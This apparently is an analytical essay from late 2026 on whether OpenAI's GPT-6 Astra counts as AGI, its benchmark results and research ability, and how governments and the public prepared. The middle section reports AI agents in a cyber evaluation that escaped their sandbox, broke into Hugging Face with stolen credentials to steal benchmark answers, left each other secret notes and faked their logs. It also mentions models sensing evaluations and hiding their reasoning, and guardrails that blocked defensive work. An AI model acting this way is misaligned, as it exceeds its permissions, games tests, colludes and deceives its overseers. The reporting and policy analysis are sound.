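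On a strict reading, the forecast requires an official declaration in the company's own name, like the one the October 2025 agreement provided for. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) argued in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI had not officially declared AGI, and that Brockman had made a claim about history, which people can judge only in retrospect. No official declaration was publicly known by early December. On this reading, the forecast could still come true, because Roose's period runs to the end of 2027, but that may have become less likely. While the clause was in force, an official declaration could have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations to Microsoft. Now the company would gain little from a declaration and would invite dispute, and Brockman can get the publicity without one.

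Huang's September post does not fulfill Roose's forecast on either reading. Roose predicted that a company would claim it had created AGI, but Huang was praising a customer's model.

The loose reading is closer to Roose's words. He wrote that companies "will claim" AGI, which does not require a board resolution. He also expected people to dispute whether the system was real AGI, and they began doing so within days. His forecast of a claim has therefore come true, though the claim was less definite than his wording might suggest, because the man who made it invited everyone to decide for themselves.

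### Astra and the unfamiliar games

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. The foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished. Counting actions shows how much experience a player needs in order to learn, so a program that finishes by trying everything scores badly.

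Astra's score depended heavily on the harness that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, the score was 99.9 per cent. With that second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to the widely repeated comparison of the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, still shows a very large jump, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

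Memory seems to explain most of the gap between Astra's two scores. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the more generous harness. Nvidia built a harness that took a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. These results make it harder to credit Astra alone with a breakthrough. They are weaker evidence against the claim that a model and its software together have reached human level at these games, because people also use notebooks and calculators without losing credit for it.

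ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove this. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, with which Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum.

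### Sceptics, and one firm that said yes

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He is probably right. But a system could fail at a few such things and still manage "almost all" cognitive tasks, so these failures count against AGI only if the definition requires every human ability, as Hassabis's does.

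Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter sets its threshold in terms of economically valuable work, which involves a value judgement because what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition would also prevent anyone from showing that Astra isn't AGI, so her reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can say.

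The research firm Forrester said yes, and to its credit, it had written down its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* scored the model on building tools, teaching itself and collaborating. Astra did well at building tools, writing small software libraries during games without being asked. It learned within a session, but "the learning dies with the run". Its collaboration was limited because today's models do not build up the shared understanding that a colleague acquires over months. Forrester still called this AGI, the lowest of four stages.

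But Forrester describes that lowest stage as a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system is hard to call general, and it falls well short of both the cognitive-task definition and OpenAI's. Forrester is more convincing when it accuses the critics of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten things that a well-educated adult can supposedly do. Roytburg reports that one of them is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults have done.

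The Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas sets the bar for AGI far lower. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Early language models were general because a person could ask them to do almost anything, even though they were barely articulate, and he therefore thinks AGI arrived years ago. His definition is coherent and closer to the plain meaning of "general" than most. But it makes the date of AGI almost useless as a warning, because a system can be general in his sense and still too weak to replace anybody.

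### Theorems

In mathematics, the case for Astra rests on both benchmark scores and new theorems it helped to produce. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In December 2024, o3's score of about a quarter on that benchmark had been news. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by only 2, but no one has come close to proving it. For more than a decade, the best proved result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently brought this down to 240, and OpenAI, with Astra's help, brought it down to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years.

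The Millennium Prize result that Patel found so persuasive was a larger achievement of the same autumn. Results like these partly answer the question that the March 2025 test scores left open. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check has produced original work at the highest level, though in a field where a computer can still check the answers.

### Research and office work

AI has also improved at work that is harder to check, but much less evenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examined how the company's own researchers used AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process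 of running a finished model. OpenAI concluded that humans were still central to AI development.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can come up with a good research idea. Owen and Bye's organisation, Epoch AI, chose a training method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that the models had never seen. It then asked agents to invent a method that worked as well, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. If the human method had raised a score by 20 points, the agents' best idea would have raised it by 3.

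That is a poor result, but Epoch AI measured the agents against a single idea that had worked well enough to publish, and most human attempts at a new method also fail. The test shows that the agents couldn't match successful researchers on this problem, but not how they compare with a typical researcher on a typical month's work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argued that the usual benchmarks leave out much of research because they cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

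Ordinary office work is the most direct test of whether a model could replace a person. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small research organisation and may be a demanding employer. But the six included the two models with the highest scores on its combined index of benchmarks, and the sceptics had predicted that models could lead on benchmarks and still fail at a job.

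OpenAI's launch figures fit that pattern. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, which is more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1 per cent but still less than half. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI published no score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. The Next Web reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Astra had improved on long knowledge-work tasks but got worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

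All these numbers may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in the title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Measured against both definitions

OpenAI's definition is the clearer test, and Brockman's claim fails it. His company's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A system that completes 46 per cent of research tasks lasting a few hours, and does office work below an employer's standard, does not meet that definition, even if jobs like nursing and plumbing are left out.

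Investors seem to agree. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that signs of AGI should appear in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Each extra percentage point of growth should raise real rates by roughly one point, so an economy about to grow by 10 per cent a year should have real rates near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. Investors can be wrong, and rates reflect what they expect rather than what a model can do, but they were not behaving as if machines were about to do most human work better than people.

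The cognitive-task definition in Roose's column is closer to being met. Astra can do a very wide range of tasks, from number theory to tax forms, and someone who counted them might get a long way towards "almost all". Two large gaps remain. The models do not keep what they learn from one job to the next, as any new employee does, and so much human work depends on lasting memory. They have also shown little ability to find good new questions or methods for themselves. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and still lacks a creative spark. On the evidence available in December 2026, the capability forecast has not come true, though the gap is far smaller than most of Roose's critics expected.

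Forecasters who take the prospect of AGI seriously also say it is still to come, as Kokotajlo and Erdil both did in their November debate. Halperin, who thinks Astra is not AGI, still expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

Roose returned to the subject in *The AGI Chronicles*, and spoke about it on public radio that autumn. The programme page, KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), gives the book's subtitle as *The Inside Story of the Race to Create an Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, the goal in his column, much as it was for Altman on the podcast. The subtitle leaves open whether AGI has already arrived.

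## Whether governments and the public were unprepared

We can check Roose's judgement that society was not ready without settling whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A country that is ready for powerful AI has binding rules for frontier models, officials who can test those models, institutions that can cope with failures, and schools and employers with workable plans. The best single piece of evidence on his warning is how people responded when something went wrong in the summer of 2026.

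### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it.

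OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could attack computer systems. It had set both models to refuse fewer dangerous requests than usual. The models had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and guessed that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions. Using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took the answers from its database to cheat on the benchmark.

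The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret notes, and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four similar cases, in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident of its own.

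Hugging Face's engineers coped well with the intrusion. They had detected it, stopped it and begun to reconstruct it by the time OpenAI's staff got in touch. Fortune reported in July that Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's models for help, but the models' safety guardrails made them refuse much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Public institutions did much worse. Sixteen months after Roose's column, California had the most relevant law in the country, which required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But an official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack, which OpenAI itself called unprecedented, "did not meet the threshold", so the state had no right to a prompt report. The public therefore learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators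 it had chosen to admit. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected something irregular as early as May, and they agreed not to look into whether its safeguards had worked. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records but received little.

### State and European law

That law was SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under its main provisions, large developers must publish a safety framework, whistleblowers get legal protection, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis called this approach "very light-touch".

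Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. It would have required the leading companies to undergo annual outside audits and to have a way to shut their models down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress and had a political interest in saying so, but he is probably right that the state would have learned of the breach sooner. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the breach, because the models escaped through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about and that an annual audit could easily have missed.

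Even SB 53, the lighter law, is hard to enforce. In February 2026 Fortune reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking it when the company released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

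The breach did change minds. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

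New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it was not due to take effect until January 2027.

The European Union acted earlier and went further. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for neglecting them a year later. "Not ready" is too strong a description of European lawmaking, though the Commission could not yet impose those fines when the models broke into Hugging Face.

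### Washington's voluntary approach

The federal government spent 2025 trying to prevent rules like California's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 order aimed at the cost of complying with differing state laws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described a remarkable shift afterward among administration officials, who had dismissed such concerns for months.

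Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber abilities serious enough to need special handling. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. An earlier version had allowed 90 days of access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as the AI industry's "latest victory".

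After the breach, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. Mascellino notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves.

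Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the companies had since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The arrangement is a start, but each company hires its own auditor and faces no penalty for ignoring the findings, so a government that relies on it has not prepared very much.

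Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the deadlock in Congress partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

By 4 December there were three serious proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

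- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check the models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on independent checkers, but a company would need approval before it could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican among its backers, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

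Hashim thinks the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three but sees a serious problem with its timing. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency powers to halt a model would come almost immediately. If Congress passed the act on January 1, 2027, those delayed measures would begin in mid-2028, after the period in which Roose expected a company to claim AGI.

### Testing models and absorbing shocks

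Governments were better at measuring AI than at controlling it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. The breach showed the same ability on real networks, and OpenAI cited the institute's evaluation in its account of the incident.

Testing is also getting harder. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which testers read to learn what a model is trying to do. In 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

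The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Commenting on a proposal for compulsory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that such a rule can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also doubted the plan to build a private testing industry from nothing. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster and more independent. That is an argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two bills, if Congress pays for the staff.

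One agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was ready. It began work in 2016 on encryption that could resist quantum computers and published the first standards in 2024, although nobody had built a quantum computer able to break the old methods. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack, found by one of its models, on some mathematical problems related to this kind of encryption. NIST announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A panel of outside cryptographers had concluded that the attack did not break the standards.

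NIST could answer in three days because it had spent years on the problem and the experts already knew the standards well. That did not mean everyone else was prepared, because getting thousands of organisations to adopt a standard is harder than publishing one. Hashim and colleagues reported that the NSA urged "immediate" action that same week to upgrade cryptography, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

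In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and the agency thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This supports Roose's warning, since many organisations were unready for AI because they had never finished preparing for ordinary hackers.

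### Companies that ask for limits

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed legislation. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

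These requests are better evidence for Roose's warning than the same people's forecasts were. A prediction that AGI is near can help a company raise money, whereas a compulsory wait slows it down. The employees' letter is especially hard to explain as salesmanship, because many of them probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. The letter shows that many insiders did not trust competing companies to slow down on their own, though it doesn't show that AGI is close. A laboratory that waits 90 days alone falls 90 days behind, so the wait is bearable only if a government or an agreement among the companies applies it to all of them.

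Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulation can favour large firms. If the required tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on compliance, while a new competitor with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The leading firms could then welcome rules that look strict but mainly keep rivals out.

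The record from 2024 to 2026 does not fit this charge well. If OpenAI had wanted strict rules as a barrier to competitors, it could have supported those in SB 1047 in 2024, but its leadership opposed the bill. It also opposed SB 53 and changed its position only after its own models had embarrassed it. Rules can also exempt small firms, as SB 53 does by requiring only large developers to publish a safety framework.

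Industry influence is easier to find in weak rules. The review period in the June order shrank from 90 days to 30, and the September accord left the companies to police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't prove that he bought anything, but someone worried about capture has at least as much reason to distrust the voluntary accord as Amodei's proposals.

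### Rules written too early

A more serious objection to early rules is that legislators can't regulate dangers well before they have seen them. When eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, they called the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the breach that they had no regrets, and Khanna said regulation belonged at the federal level.

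The EU's experience gives the objection some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU had to scramble to modify its AI Act to cover generative models because the first draft predated ChatGPT. SB 53 is an even better example. Its drafters tried to anticipate the incidents that would matter, but the first big one fell outside the reporting rules because it happened during an evaluation. Anthropic's guardrails failed in a similar way when they stopped Hugging Face from using Anthropic's models to defend itself.

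Early rules did misfire, but SB 53's mistake was that it required too little. A duty to report whenever a model enters someone else's computer would have covered the breach even if nobody had foreseen it. NIST's encryption standards also came before the machine they guard against, and they worked because the agency understood the threat in precise mathematical terms. Nobody understands the dangers of AGI that well, which is a good reason to prefer reporting, inspection and staff to test models over detailed rules about particular abilities. SB 53 at least leaves room for correction, since it requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

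Nobody can say how SB 1047 would have turned out, because it was vetoed. Its audits and shutdown requirement might have been clumsy or expensive. A badly designed federal law could do more lasting damage, because it could stop the states from fixing its mistakes. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act, an earlier proposal in Congress, was the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would have overridden so many state laws.

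### Schools, jobs and public opinion

In September 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of AI. New York City's ban covers generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium applies to all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). A ban can be sensible while teachers work out what helps children learn, but it postpones deciding what to teach pupils who will work alongside these systems.

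Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in the autumn of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Press reports linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. Students who avoided the subject for that reason may be right, but they are guessing. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree widely about what AI will be able to do by then, and universities cannot tell applicants whom to believe.

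The federal measures of 2026 offered workers very little. The June order dealt with cyber defence and access to models, and the September accord dealt with safety controls inside the companies. Neither included anything for people who lose their jobs to AI, although job loss is one of the easier consequences to prepare for, because retraining and unemployment insurance are useful in any recession.

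Public opinion has moved further than policy. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found similar concern. It also found that 21 per cent of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot measure in the midterm elections. In March 2025 Roose thought that most people did not understand how big the change was. By the autumn of 2026 Americans did not seem complacent, though people who are worried may still not know what to do.
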